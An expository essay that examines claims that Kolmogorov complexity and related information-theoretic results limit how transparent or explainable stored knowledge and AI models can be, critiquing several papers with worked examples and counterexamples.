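# Does information theory limit how transparent stored knowledge can be?

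## The claim, and the measures of information it relies on

A knowledge representation is any stored form of knowledge from which a person or a machine can produce answers. Examples include a table of town populations, a set of logical rules, a computer program and the weights of a neural network, which are the numbers that training adjusts. They vary in how easy they are to consult and follow. Anyone can look up a town in the table, but nobody can look at seven billion network weights and tell what knowledge they store. Information theory is the branch of mathematics that measures how many bits it takes to write something down. Claude Shannon founded it in 1948 for communication engineering, and in the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently developed a second version that measures the length of computer programs.

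Several writers have since used the second version to argue that transparency has a mathematical limit. They hold that knowledge rich enough to be useful takes so many bits to write down that people cannot read it in any form.

### The strong claim and the weak claim

The strong claim is that knowledge that is complex enough must be opaque, and the weak claim is that a complete account of it must be long. People who argue for the strong claim often prove only the weak one, which does not imply it. For example, a national telephone directory is too long for anyone to read through, but it is not opaque.

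*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) presents the boldest recent version of the strong claim. Its argument about large language models (LLMs), the networks behind chatbots, is a proof by contradiction. If someone could fully explain an LLM, a set of human-readable rules would describe its behaviour on every input. Those rules would amount to an expert system, the type of program that engineers in the 1980s built by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules. But expert systems are weaker than LLMs, so the rules must miss some of the LLM's capabilities, and Cheng concludes that these are the valuable ones.

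The proof's weak step concerns expert systems. The rule sets people wrote by hand were weaker than LLMs, but it doesn't follow that every possible rule set is weaker, including ones a million times longer. Cheng replies that skill depends on variables so tightly coupled that discrete rules cannot capture them at any length. But an LLM runs on a digital computer as a finite list of instructions applied to numbers of finite precision, so discrete rules that reproduce it exactly do exist. The proof assumes an answer to the question at issue, which is whether a person could understand those rules.

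Unlike Cheng's proof, an older argument in Yampolskiy's *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) uses a measure of information. Yampolskiy imagines a network that decides on mortgages from a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that names only the two most heavily weighted facts is inaccurate, because the other 98 contributed too. An explanation that lists all hundred, with their weights, is just a copy of the network. A useful explanation therefore has to be simpler than the whole model but keep everything relevant to the decision, which is a form of lossless compression. Some strings of bits can't be losslessly compressed, so Yampolskiy concludes that some decisions have no explanation that is both fully accurate and comprehensible.

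This also requires the premise that an explanation no shorter than the model cannot be comprehensible. The existence of incompressible strings does not establish that premise, or show that any actual mortgage decision is one of those strings. In his own survey of the literature, Yampolskiy quotes a warning from José Hernández-Orallo and a co-author that Kolmogorov complexity measures how much information a thing contains, not how hard it is to understand.

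A theorem supports the weak claim. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that four things cannot all hold: a complex environment, an AI system that performs well in it, an explanation that matches the system's behaviour completely, and an explanation that people can interpret. They leave "interpret" undefined and assume that an interpretable explanation must be short, because people can read and remember only so much. They state explicitly that shortness is not sufficient. Their figures make these human limits plausible. A person reading English nonstop at 238 words a minute would read about 4 billion bits in a year. A small language model with 7 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 56 billion bits, or about fourteen years of such reading. For memory, they cite the record for reciting π, which is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits.

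Those figures show that nobody can take in the whole of such a file, but not whether a person could find one chosen fact in it, as they can in the telephone directory.

### Three meanings of transparency

"Transparency" covers different properties that do not always occur together. Inspectability is how easily a person or a machine can read a chosen fact or property out of a representation. A telephone directory is highly inspectable, since finding a subscriber takes seconds. Comprehensibility is how well a person who studies a representation can predict its answers and the reasons for them. The directory lacks this property, because someone could study it for a month and still have no idea what number the next new subscriber will get.

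It is also possible to understand a text without being able to locate a particular detail in it. A reader who has just finished a detective novel can say who did it and why, and could make a fair guess at what the inspector would have done if the butler had confessed in chapter two. But the same reader would have to leaf through the book to find the page where the gardener first mentions the missing key.

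Psychologists and computer scientists have measured comprehensibility. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues based their definition on the reading tests that schools give to children. They define a program's comprehensibility, for a given group of people, as the average accuracy with which those people can apply it to new cases after studying it briefly and without looking at it again. For example, one program defines a relation called only "p" in terms of fathers and mothers, and a participant who works out that "p" means grandparent will answer new questions about it correctly. The paper defines a program's size separately, as the number of symbols in it, and treats the link between size and comprehension as a hypothesis to test on people, whereas Yampolskiy's argument assumes that link.

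The third property, faithfulness, applies to explanations. It is how closely an explanation agrees with the thing it explains, over the inputs that matter. The map of the London Underground is quick to consult and easy to understand. It is faithful about where to change trains but not about distances, so a visitor may ride between two stations that are a few minutes' walk apart. By contrast, a photocopy of a contract in a language the reader does not know is completely faithful to the original but explains nothing to that reader.

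Researchers who study language models usually distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. A text generator trained on human-written explanations can produce convincing reasons with no guarantee that the model used them. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome when the explanation has legal consequences. Faithfulness has proved easier to define than to measure. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), nobody can observe a model's decision-making directly, so researchers use various proxies, whose results can differ across tasks and models.

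Suzuki and Wang need a stricter standard for their theorem. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed interpreting program can take it together with any input, even one of no practical interest, and compute the probability of each of the system's outputs to any desired precision. This definition concerns the system's behavior rather than its inner workings, but they point out that it can cover both if one counts the system's internal states as part of its output.

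### Entropy belongs to a source, Kolmogorov complexity to an object

Shannon's measure applies to a source of messages whose probabilities are known. If the source emits message x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H = Σ p(x) · log₂(1/p(x)),

the average of log₂(1/p(x)) over all the messages. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.469 bits, because most of its tosses surprise nobody. The formula earns its place through a theorem about codes. Give each message a code word, in such a way that no code word is the beginning of another, so that a receiver can always tell where one ends. Shannon proved that the best such code has an average length of at least H and at most H + 1 bits.

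Kolmogorov complexity is defined without probabilities. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts, on a fixed universal computer (one that can run any program). A million repetitions of "01" have a small K, since one line of code prints them all. The first million binary digits of π look patternless but also have a small K, because a fixed program for π needs only the number of digits to print, which takes about 30 bits to specify. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has a K close to a million. An object like this, with no description noticeably shorter than itself, is called incompressible.

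Shannon entropy and Kolmogorov complexity (K) can differ by any amount. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2010) gives an example in each direction. A source that can send only two messages has an entropy of at most 1 bit, but each message may have an enormous K. A source that sends every string of 9,999,999,999,999,999 bits with equal probability has an entropy of that many bits, but one of those strings is all ones and can be described in about 55 bits. Kolmogorov's own example was that entropy suits a stream of congratulatory telegrams, whereas it is unclear what source a novel came from or how probable the other novels were.

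A stored body of knowledge is more like the novel, because the question is about a single object, one table or one trained network. This is why the writers on opacity use K.

On average, though, the two measures nearly agree. If a source follows a computable probability law, the average K of its messages is at least the entropy and exceeds it by at most the K of the law plus a constant. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a set of notes on the subject, gives a short argument for the upper limit. It uses one program D that decodes Shannon's code for the source. D followed by the code word for a message x is a program that prints x, and its average length is the length of D plus the entropy. The lower limit holds because the shortest programs form a code, and no code has an average length below the entropy.

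### What the constant hides, and why nobody can compute K

The definition of K mentions a fixed computer, and a different computer or programming language would give different numbers. The invariance theorem limits the damage. Take two general-purpose languages, say LISP and Java. Someone can write a Java-to-LISP translator in LISP. Put the translator in front of the shortest Java program for x and the result is a LISP program for x, so the LISP complexity exceeds the Java complexity by no more than a constant that depends on the translator. The same holds with the languages exchanged. Hence

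|K_LISP(x) − K_Java(x)| ≤ c,

where c depends on the two languages and not on x.

The constant c hardly matters for very large objects, but for small ones it can be larger than K itself. For example, a programmer could design a language in which the single instruction "A" prints one particular table of a thousand facts. In that language the table has a K of a few bits. The theorem still holds, because c has grown to about the size of the table. So a figure for the complexity of a modest body of knowledge means little unless the language is specified. Applying K to human readers is harder still, because the theorem relates languages for which someone can write a translator, and nobody has written one for the concepts in a person's head.

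K is also awkward because no program can compute it for every string. If a million-bit program could, a second program could use it to check all strings in order of length and print the first one whose K is at least two million. The search loop and the number "two million" add perhaps a thousand bits, so the second program would be about 1,001,000 bits long. But it would print a string that no program shorter than two million bits can print. This is a contradiction, so the first program cannot exist.

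The length of a compressed file plus the length of the program that decompresses it gives an upper limit on K. Better compression may lower that limit, but there is no general way to know when it can go no lower, because a shorter program that is still running might eventually halt and print the file. In *Inspiring, Enigmatic, Incomplete*, an introduction to Kolmogorov's founding paper of 1965, DeDeo writes that outsiders have misread few papers so badly, which is perhaps to be expected when nobody can ever calculate the measure the paper defines. Suzuki and Wang concede that there is little hope of computing the complexity term in their own theorem. Compression experiments can therefore refute the claim that a particular network's knowledge is incompressible, but they cannot confirm it.

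### Two-part codes

Statisticians avoid the problem by fixing a code for models and a code for data, then comparing lengths within those codes instead of searching for the shortest program of all. A two-part code splits a description into a model, which describes the regularities, and a remainder, which records whatever the model leaves unexplained. The principle of minimum description length (MDL) is to choose the model that minimizes the total length of the two parts.

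For example, suppose a coin lands heads in 900 of 1,000 throws. Without a model, recording the throws takes 1,000 bits, one per throw. With a model, the record first states the number of heads, which takes 10 bits because that number lies between 0 and 1,000. A code designed for a coin with that bias then takes 0.469 bits per throw, or 469 bits in all. The total is 479 bits, less than half of what the record takes without a model, so under MDL the bias counts as real. If the coin had landed heads 510 times, encoding the throws would have taken 999.7 bits and the total would have been about 1,010, which is worse than using no model. Under MDL, the ten extra heads would then count as chance. The break-even point is near 560 heads.

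The choice of available models also matters. If the throws had alternated strictly between heads and tails, a model that records only the number of heads (500) would save nothing, while the rule "alternate, starting with heads" would leave no remainder.

Of the 479 bits for the biased coin, ten hold everything that helps in betting on the next throw, and the rest record how these particular throws happened to land. As in the weak claim, a complete description of the sequence has to be long, but the part worth understanding is tiny. This point should not be pushed too far, because sometimes people want exactly the details that don't help with prediction, such as the numbers in a telephone directory, which contains little else.

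The theorem of Suzuki and Wang is easier to read with this in mind. Let Q(y|x) be the probability that an AI system gives to the correct output y when the input is x. If e is a completely faithful explanation of how the system treats x, then, leaving aside a constant and a logarithmic term,

log₂(1/Q(y|x)) + length of e ≥ C(y|x),

where C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. The left side is a two-part code. The explanation acts as the model, the bits needed to pick out y given the system's probabilities are the remainder, and together they amount to a program for y, which cannot be shorter than the shortest one. A good system makes the first term small on average. If C is large on average, the explanation has to make up the difference.

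The size of the difference depends on why C is large. The coin's thousand throws have a C of several hundred bits, but a predictor that knows the bias leaves a remainder of nearly the same size, so the inequality allows a very short explanation. It requires a long one only where the regularities themselves take many bits to write down. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that human language is such a case, citing how poorly machines wrote before very large models existed.

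### A thousand facts in three files

All of this concerns length, which has little to do with access. Suppose a surveyor has made a list of the heights above sea level of 1,000 towns. Each line has 32 characters of 8 bits, so the list takes up 256,000 bits. The surveyor keeps it in three forms: a table in alphabetical order, a compressed archive of, say, 100,000 bits, and a copy of the table encrypted with a secret 128-bit key.

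The table is easy to use. Open it in the middle, see whether the town comes before or after, and repeat with the half that remains. Ten steps or so are enough for a thousand towns. In the archive a person can see nothing at all, and a computer will typically have to unpack everything that comes before the wanted line, though for a file of this size that takes an instant. The encrypted copy is as long as the table and looks like coin tosses. Whoever holds the key can turn it back into the table at once. Whoever does not must find the key, and there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ candidates. At a trillion a second, trying them all would take some ten billion billion years. (This assumes that the cipher has no flaw that allows a shortcut, in other words that its output is pseudorandom: no feasible test can tell it from coin tosses.)

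The three files have almost the same K. A program that prints the table, plus a compressor, prints the archive, and a program that prints the archive, plus a decompressor, prints the table. For the encrypted copy, take the shortest program for the table and add the key and the encryption routine. The result prints the encrypted file, so

K(encrypted file) ≤ K(table) + 128 + c,

where c covers the routine and a little code to join the pieces. Decryption gives the same inequality with the two files exchanged. For a list this small c is not negligible, since a cipher might take a kilobyte or two of code, but it stays the same if the surveyor goes on to record a million towns.

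| Form of the 1,000 facts | Length of the file | Kolmogorov complexity | Work needed to read one fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table in alphabetical order | 256,000 bits | K(table) | about 10 comparisons |
| Compressed archive | 100,000 bits | K(table), give or take a constant | unpacking, often from the beginning |
| Encrypted copy, without the key | 256,000 bits | at most K(table) + 128 + a constant | a search through about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys |

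Ordinary compression software would find no pattern in the encrypted copy and would estimate its complexity at the full 256,000 bits, although the true K is at most about 100,000 bits plus the key and some fixed code. Conditional complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces one thing given another, is no better a guide to access. By that measure, anyone who has the encrypted file is within 128 bits and a constant of having the whole table.

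Conversely, replacing the heights in the table with random numbers of the same length raises K as far as those columns allow, because the numbers can't be compressed, but looking up a town still takes ten steps. K measures length, not ease of access, so an unreadable file can have a much lower K than one that is easy to consult. This is awkward for any definition that uses K to test what people can understand. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025), for example, counts a function as interpretable if its K falls below a threshold that stands for human cognitive capacity. If that threshold were a little above the K of the encrypted file, the original table and the encrypted copy would both pass, and the table of random numbers could fail.

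## Theorems on incompressibility: what they rule out

Counting programs proves that most strings of bits are incompressible. A program is itself a string of bits. There is one string of length 0, two of length 1, four of length 2 and so on, so there are at most 2ᵐ − 1 programs shorter than m bits. Each prints at most one object, so fewer than 2ᵐ objects have a K below m. Of the 2ⁿ strings of length n, then, fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ have a K below n − 10. This means that fewer than one in 1,024 can be printed by a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string, and fewer than one in a million by a program more than 20 bits shorter.

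Compression software works well on everyday files only because those files are very unusual strings. Of all possible one-megabyte files (8 million bits), fewer than one in 2^80,000 has a description more than 1 percent shorter than the file.

A body of knowledge that settles n yes-or-no questions is a string of n bits, so by the same counting argument, no notation can state most possible bodies of knowledge briefly. But the argument gives them all equal weight, including the vast majority that look like coin tosses, and it doesn't identify any particular one as incompressible. The knowledge people want to store is seldom a random draw from that collection. In *The Complexity of Information Extraction*, Abu-Mostafa (1986) studied decision problems based on natural data, such as pattern recognition, and concluded that they are only partly random in Kolmogorov's sense and have low entropy.

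### No proof that an account is the shortest

Chaitin's 1974 theorem implies that, beyond a certain length, it is impossible to prove that an account of a network is the shortest one possible. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer can list and check. For any formal system that proves only true statements, there is a number L such that the system cannot prove "K(x) > L" for any particular string x, although the statement is true of all but finitely many strings.

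The proof resembles the argument that no program can compute K. Hasan (2026) gives a short version in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*. It uses a program that goes through all possible proofs in order, stops at the first one that establishes "K(x) > n" for some x, and prints that x. The program needs a fixed number of bits for the axioms, the proof checker and the search loop, plus a few more to write down n. Once n is larger than this total, a successful search would print a string that no program so short can print, so the system contains no such proof.

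Suppose the axioms, checker and loop take 10,000 bits, so the limit L is a little over 10,000. Someone then tosses a fair coin 12,000 times and writes down the results. By the counting argument, the chance that this record has a K of 11,000 or less is below one in 2^999. Anyone who watched the tosses can be practically certain that its K is above 11,000, but the system cannot prove that this record or any other string has a K that high. Adding axioms raises the limit only by roughly the number of bits in the new axioms.

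The same system cannot certify that a 50,000-bit account of some network is the shortest possible, because that would mean proving that something has a K of at least 50,000. This is mainly a problem for the strong claim that a particular network's knowledge is irreducibly long. Its supporters can't prove it once the length passes the limit, whereas an opponent can refute it by producing a shorter account. The restriction applies to accounts in a universal language, and in a weaker language the question may have a provable answer. For example, a computer can find the smallest decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no questions) that reproduces a finite table by trying trees in order of size.

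A complete list of the incompressible strings would let someone with unlimited time work out whether any given program ever halts, which no ordinary program can do for every case. But Milovanov (2026), in *Limit on the computational power of C-random strings*, constructs a universal machine for which no algorithm that consults the list can solve this halting problem in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the length of the input.

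Hasan uses Chaitin's argument to reach a much broader conclusion, that no fixed verifier can certify every case in which an AI system complies with a safety policy, once the cases are complex enough. The theorem doesn't support this, because it shows only that no formal system can prove the joint statement "x complies and K(x) > n" for large n. The unprovable part is K(x) > n, which a verifier doesn't need to prove in order to certify that x complies. For example, suppose the policy requires the record of an interaction to contain an even number of ones. Half of all strings comply, and most of those are incompressible, but a verifier can certify each of them by counting the ones.

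Hasan recommends that AI systems instead attach a proof of compliance to each output. That would not help if the conclusion were right. Hasan defines certification as the existence of a proof that the checker accepts, so an output that no verifier could certify would have no proof to attach.

### A definition of "interpretable"

Rao's 2025 paper is the most detailed attempt to turn these ideas into limits on explanation. Rao treats a model as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as another function g that approximates f. An explanation counts as interpretable if K(g) is at most k, the threshold for human capacity. Rao measures both the expected error, which is the average disagreement between f and g over the inputs that occur in practice, and the worst-case error, which is the largest disagreement on any input. The central quantity is the smallest error that any interpretable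 explanation can achieve.

The main result, the Complexity Gap Theorem, is that any explanation g whose K is lower than that of the model f by more than a constant must disagree with f on at least one input. This follows from the definition of K, because if g and f gave the same answer on every input, they would be the same function and have the same K. Rao's proof is a slightly longer version of this argument.

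The theorem is correct, but its only connection to human understanding is the label on k. The same proof would work if k were the capacity of a memory chip. The theorem would be about people only if the functions with a low K were the ones people can understand, and Rao assumes this in the definition instead of showing it. The surveyor's encrypted file is an earlier example of how much having a low K and being understandable can differ.

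Rao next tries to say how large the disagreement must be. According to the error-complexity trade-off theorem, the worst-case error of a simpler explanation is at least the smallest possible distance between a correct output and an incorrect one. For a model that answers yes or no, every simpler explanation therefore has the maximum worst-case error, whether it is wrong on one input or all. For a model whose output can be any real number, the bound is zero, because a wrong output can be arbitrarily close to the right one.

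This does little to restrict useful explanations. For example, a classifier might take 60-bit inputs and answer yes when the last bit is 1, except on the roughly one million inputs that begin with 40 zeros, for which it looks up its answer in a table of coin tosses. The table gives the classifier a K of about a million bits. The explanation "yes if the last bit is 1" fits on one line, and if all inputs are equally likely, it is wrong on about one in two trillion. If the exceptional inputs never occur, its expected error is zero. This contradicts one of Rao's lemmas, that an explanation with a lower K than the model's always has an expected error above zero.

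### Random functions

The classifier is easy to explain because its random part hardly ever matters. Rao also considers functions that are random throughout, where a fair coin toss decides the answer to each n-bit input. The list of all 2ⁿ answers is the function's truth table. Rao's Theorem 2.21 states that, with very high probability, every explanation with a K of up to about 2ⁿ − n has an expected error of at least 1/4. An explanation therefore gets at least a quarter of the answers wrong unless it is almost as long as the whole table.

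The theorem fails as printed. For n = 20, the truth table has 1,048,576 entries. An explanation can store the first three quarters of them in 786,432 bits and answer "no" for the rest. It gets about half of the remaining 262,144 entries wrong, which is about 12.5 percent of the whole table and half the minimum error the theorem allows. The explanation is also about 262,000 bits below the theorem's upper limit on K, which leaves far more room than the short program that reads the stored table would need.

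The mistake is in the last step of the proof. Rao correctly calculates that any one explanation, fixed in advance, has a chance of at most 2^(−0.18 × 2ⁿ) of matching more than three quarters of the table. To cover all explanations, Rao multiplies this by their number, about 2^(k+1). When k is close to 2ⁿ, the product is about 2^(0.82 × 2ⁿ). Rao asserts that this is tiny, but it is far greater than 1 and therefore useless as a bound on a probability. The calculation works if k stays a little below 0.18 × 2ⁿ, or about 189,000 bits when n = 20, so a theorem of this kind is true over a much narrower range.

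Rate-distortion theory, a branch of Shannon's information theory, gives the exact minimum length of a description that may contain a given share of errors. For entries that behave like fair coin tosses, the minimum is 1 − H(D) bits per entry, where D is the share of errors and H(D) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability D. H(1/4) is about 0.811, so an explanation that gets a quarter of the entries wrong needs about 0.189 bits per entry.

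| Share of wrong answers allowed | Bits needed for a random function of 20 bits | Share of the truth table's length |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,048,576 | 100% |
| 1% | about 964,000 | 92% |
| 5% | about 748,000 | 71% |
| 12.5% | about 479,000 | 46% |
| 25% | about 198,000 | 19% |
| 50% | almost none | about 0% |

These figures leave out a small overhead. So few bits are enough because the explanation only has to give the number of the right sample in a fixed list of truth tables. The list is long enough that every possible truth table agrees with some sample on at least three quarters of its entries. A short program can find such a list by trying every possibility in a fixed order, so the list adds almost nothing to K, although the search would take an extremely long time. The simple method of storing half the table and answering "no" to the rest also gives 25 percent errors, but it needs 524,288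 bits.

Even after the correction, random functions are hard to explain. Any description much shorter than a fifth of the table gets more than a quarter of the answers wrong, which is not much better than guessing. But accuracy improves steadily as the description gets longer, with the first bits helping most, whereas in Rao's version errors stay large until the explanation is nearly complete.

### Smooth functions and local explanations

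Many models give similar outputs for similar inputs, and Rao has separate theorems for such models. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if moving the input by some distance never changes the output by more than L times that distance. Rao considers inputs with d coordinates, each between 0 and 1. We can explain such a function to within an error δ by dividing the input space into small cubes and storing the function's value at the centre of each one. This explanation has a K of the order of (L/δ)ᵈ · log(L/δ).

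With L = 1 and an allowed error of 0.1, the cube method stores 8 × 8 = 64 values for two coordinates and 16¹⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, for ten. Rao concludes that high-dimensional models are hard to explain because the length of an explanation grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. But the cube method gives only an upper bound on the length. For example, the function that returns its first coordinate and ignores the others is Lipschitz with L = 1, and its explanation fits on one line in any number of dimensions.

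Some smooth functions do need very long explanations, as a different construction shows. Suppose the ten-dimensional space is divided into 5¹⁰ (9,765,625) cubes with sides of 0.2, and each cube contains a pyramid of height 0.1 that points up or down depending on a coin toss. The resulting surface is Lipschitz with L = 1. Any explanation that is everywhere within less than 0.1 of it reveals the result of every toss, because it must be positive at the centre of each upward pyramid and negative at the centre of each downward one. For most sequences of tosses, its K is therefore close to ten million bits. The exponential growth is real for the worst smooth functions, but knowing that a model is smooth isn't enough to determine whether it is one of them.

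In Theorem 3.4, Rao claims that for every Lipschitz function, any explanation with a K of at most k has a worst-case error of at least some constant times L · 2^(−k/d). A constant function is a counterexample. A model that always outputs 5 satisfies the Lipschitz condition for every L, and the explanation "always 5" has a tiny K and no error. The function that returns its first coordinate is a less trivial counterexample. It also refutes a bound that Rao gives for linear models, since it is linear and serves as its own explanation with no error.

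The proof goes wrong because Rao confuses the number of programs with the number of regions that a single program can define. There are fewer than 2^(k+1) programs of at most k bits, and Rao infers that each one can divide the input space into at most 2^(k+1) regions. But one line of code that rounds ten coordinates to three decimal places creates about 10³⁰ regions. Rao also treats the Lipschitz condition, which limits how much the function can vary within a region, as a guarantee that the function varies that much.

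Rao proves that explanations have diminishing returns past some threshold, meaning that each additional bit reduces the error by no more than the one before. This is trivially true because the threshold can be set where k reaches the K of the model, and from there the error is already zero. Returns need not diminish for any explanation shorter than the model.

Explaining a model's behaviour near a single input is easier than explaining its behaviour everywhere. A global explanation also serves as a local one at every input, so on average the best local explanation does at least as well. Rao also claims that the K of a local explanation grows only with the logarithm of L · r/δ, where r is the radius of the neighbourhood, and cites this as a reason why LIME and SHAP, two popular methods for explaining individual predictions, are more tractable than global methods.

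The claim is correct for a very small neighbourhood, because the function barely changes there and a single number describes it. Someone refused a mortgage would in effect be told that "applicants almost identical to you also score about 0.3", which is accurate but gives no reason for the score. For larger neighbourhoods, Rao describes a program that works out which small region an input falls in and returns the right value for that region. The program would have to store or compute those values, and Rao does not count them. If the neighbourhood covers the whole space, the local explanation is a global one, and the pyramids show that it can need millions of bits where Rao's formula gives a logarithm.

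Rao has a more useful result about the inputs that occur in practice. Data with a thousand coordinates may lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, just as a crumpled sheet of paper is still a two-dimensional surface in three-dimensional space. For a smooth function on such data, the upper bound on explanation length grows with an exponent of 10 instead of 1,000. This is still only an upper bound, but it shows that the number of raw inputs can be a very poor guide to how long an explanation has to be.

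### The argument about regulation

Rao concludes from these results that no regulatory framework can simultaneously pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible explanation error. Rao calls this the Regulatory Impossibility Theorem. The proof sets a limit, k_human, on the complexity people can handle. If capabilities are unrestricted, a model's K can exceed that limit by any amount. Every explanation within the limit then has some error, and Rao adds that this error becomes non-negligible as the gap widens.

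That addition doesn't follow. Rao supports it with the error-complexity trade-off, but the bound in that theorem doesn't depend on the size of the gap. The 60-bit classifier, for example, has a K of about a million bits and a one-line explanation that fails once in two trillion cases. However, a law covering every possible function would cover random ones too, and most of those have no explanation that is both short and accurate. How closely the systems people use resemble random functions has to be measured.

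Rao suggests that regulators could restrict the complexity of models, tolerate some error in explanations, or give up on human interpretation and look for other standards. Rao also recommends stricter error limits for riskier uses, and different explanations for different purposes, since an auditor and a customer may not need the same things. These suggestions are reasonable and don't depend on the faulty theorems. Even without the theorems, a rule that requires "full explainability" is a bad rule if it doesn't specify how much error is acceptable and on which inputs.

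*The Explainability Trilemma*, a 2026 essay in a newsletter on AI assurance, argues that several regulatory frameworks assume something Rao has proved impossible. Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations deploying them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The UK Ministry of Defence requires relevant staff to understand AI systems and their outputs. In joint guidance, American, Canadian and British medical device regulators ask manufacturers to communicate how a model reaches its outputs, but only "when this information is available and easily understood."

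As the essay describes them, none of these provisions requires an explanation that matches the model on every possible input, so the Complexity Gap Theorem doesn't conflict with them. A hospital can interpret a diagnosis and use it appropriately without being able to predict the model's output on unrelated inputs, such as a photograph of a bus.

The essay concedes much of this. In its example of a model that classifies retinal scans, a simple explanation might differ from the model only on combinations of measurements that no real eye could produce. Those differences could start to matter with a new patient population, a new type of sensor, or an adversary who deliberately looks for inputs on which the model and the explanation disagree. The essay recommends recording which inputs an explanation is meant to cover and monitoring whether the system still receives such inputs. This is good advice,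 and it addresses faithfulness over the inputs that matter, which people can test.

Suzuki and Wang similarly conclude from their own theorem that research should aim to explain the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use, and that regulation should start from the premise that explanations are never completely faithful. Their theorem is sounder than most of Rao's, but the minimum length it sets for an explanation is surprisingly low. That minimum depends on the length of the shortest program that turns the input into the correct answer. Since a program can simply contain the answer and print it, the shortest one is never longer than the answer by more than a constant.

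At the 4.6 characters per word they assume and 7 bits per character, a 500-word reply is about 16,000 bits. The theorem therefore never requires an explanation of the system's behaviour on that question to be much longer than 16,000 bits, or about two minutes' reading. They derive their minimum for a global explanation from the minimums for local ones, so it is no higher, and far below the 56 billion bits of a small model's weights. A complete account of everything the model does may still have to be enormous, but for the simpler reason behind Rao's gap theorem. Such an account determines the model's whole behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour.

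### A readable language costs only a constant

None of these theorems implies that knowledge takes much more space to store in a readable notation. By the invariance theorem, changing the universal language adds at most a constant to the length of the shortest program, and the new language can be one that people find easier to read. For example, someone can convert a machine-code program to Python by writing a Python program that imitates the processor and appending the machine code as a string of data. If the imitation takes 100,000 bits, then the shortest Python program for any body of knowledge is at most 100,000 bits longer than the shortest machine-code program.

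The readable language could also consist of if-then rules, or of stilted English in which every sentence is an instruction. In a universal language of rules, the exact rule set missing from Cheng's argument needs to be only a constant longer than the LLM's file. This isn't guaranteed for weaker languages, such as plain decision trees, because they may be unable to simulate the processor.

The same construction shows why a readable language does not guarantee a readable program. The Python program consists of a clearly written processor emulator, followed by a long string that is as obscure as the machine code it encodes. A reader could understand every line of the emulator and still learn nothing about the knowledge stored in the string.

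A program that people can follow may well be longer than the shortest one. It might repeat itself, spell out intermediate steps, or store results that a shorter program would recompute. The surveyor's alphabetical table is more than twice as long as the compressed archive, and far easier to use. K gives no upper limit on this extra length, and there is no theorem that it must be large.

Transparency has a limit only if we cap how much a reader can take in. If an explanation can have at most B bits, there are fewer than 2^(B+1) possible explanations, so fewer than 2^(B+1) behaviours can have a complete explanation. If B is 233,000, the amount of information in the record-breaking recitation of π, then it is certain that nearly all of the 2^1,048,576 yes-or-no functions of 20 bits have no complete explanation within the cap.

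Suzuki and Wang anticipate the objection that a long explanation might still be readable if it is regular, like "01" written a million times. They reply that a regular text always has a short equivalent, so their theorem covers it. This is correct, but an irregular long text can also be usable if the reader only has to find the part that answers a question. A cap on length makes much less sense in that case than when the reader has to memorise or read the whole explanation. The surveyor's table, at 256,000 bits, is over the cap of 233,000, but anyone can still look up a town in it.

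## Theorems on structure and computing time: why a short description can be opaque

K counts every bit in the shortest description of an object, whether the bit records a regularity or an accident, and does not include the time needed to find or run that description. Both points matter for transparency, because readers may not need the accidental bits, and a description of a few dozen bits is useless to them if it takes longer than the age of the universe to produce an answer. Mathematicians have therefore looked for measures that separate structure from noise, and for measures that include computing time.

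### Separating regularities from noise

One way to describe a record of 1,000 coin throws is to name a set of records that contains it and then give its position in a list of the set's members. If the coin landed heads 900 times, a good set is "all records with exactly 900 heads". Naming a set S takes K(S) bits, the length of the shortest program that lists its members. The position takes log₂|S| bits, where |S| is the number of members. This description is called a two-part code, and the set is its model.

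Kolmogorov's structure function shows how short the position can be if the name of the set may have at most α bits:

h(α) = min { log₂|S| : S contains x and K(S) ≤ α },

where x is the record. Leaving constants aside, a name of 0 bits allows only the set of all 2^1,000 records, so the position takes 1,000 bits. Ten bits are enough to state the number of heads, which cuts the position to 464 bits. From there on, for a typical record, an extra bit in the name can do no better than say which half of the remaining list contains x, and this shortens the position by one bit. At 474 bits only x itself is left. The first ten bits therefore save 536, and every later bit saves one. The bend in the curve marks where the regularities end and the noise begins.

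A set S is an algorithmic sufficient statistic for x if K(S) + log₂|S| is about equal to K(x), meaning that describing S and then identifying x within it takes about as many bits as the shortest description of x. Both the set of records with 900 heads and the set containing only x meet this condition. The minimal sufficient statistic is the one with the shortest description, which here takes ten bits. Grünwald and Vitányi describe a sufficient statistic as extracting the meaningful information from the data and leaving the rest as accidental noise.

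The length of that shortest name is roughly the sophistication of x, a measure that Moshe Koppel introduced in 1988. In Koppel's version, the model is a program that turns a second string, the data, into x, and it must halt on every possible input. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that without this requirement, the model could always be a tiny interpreter for a programming language, with everything interesting contained in the data, so every string would have low sophistication.

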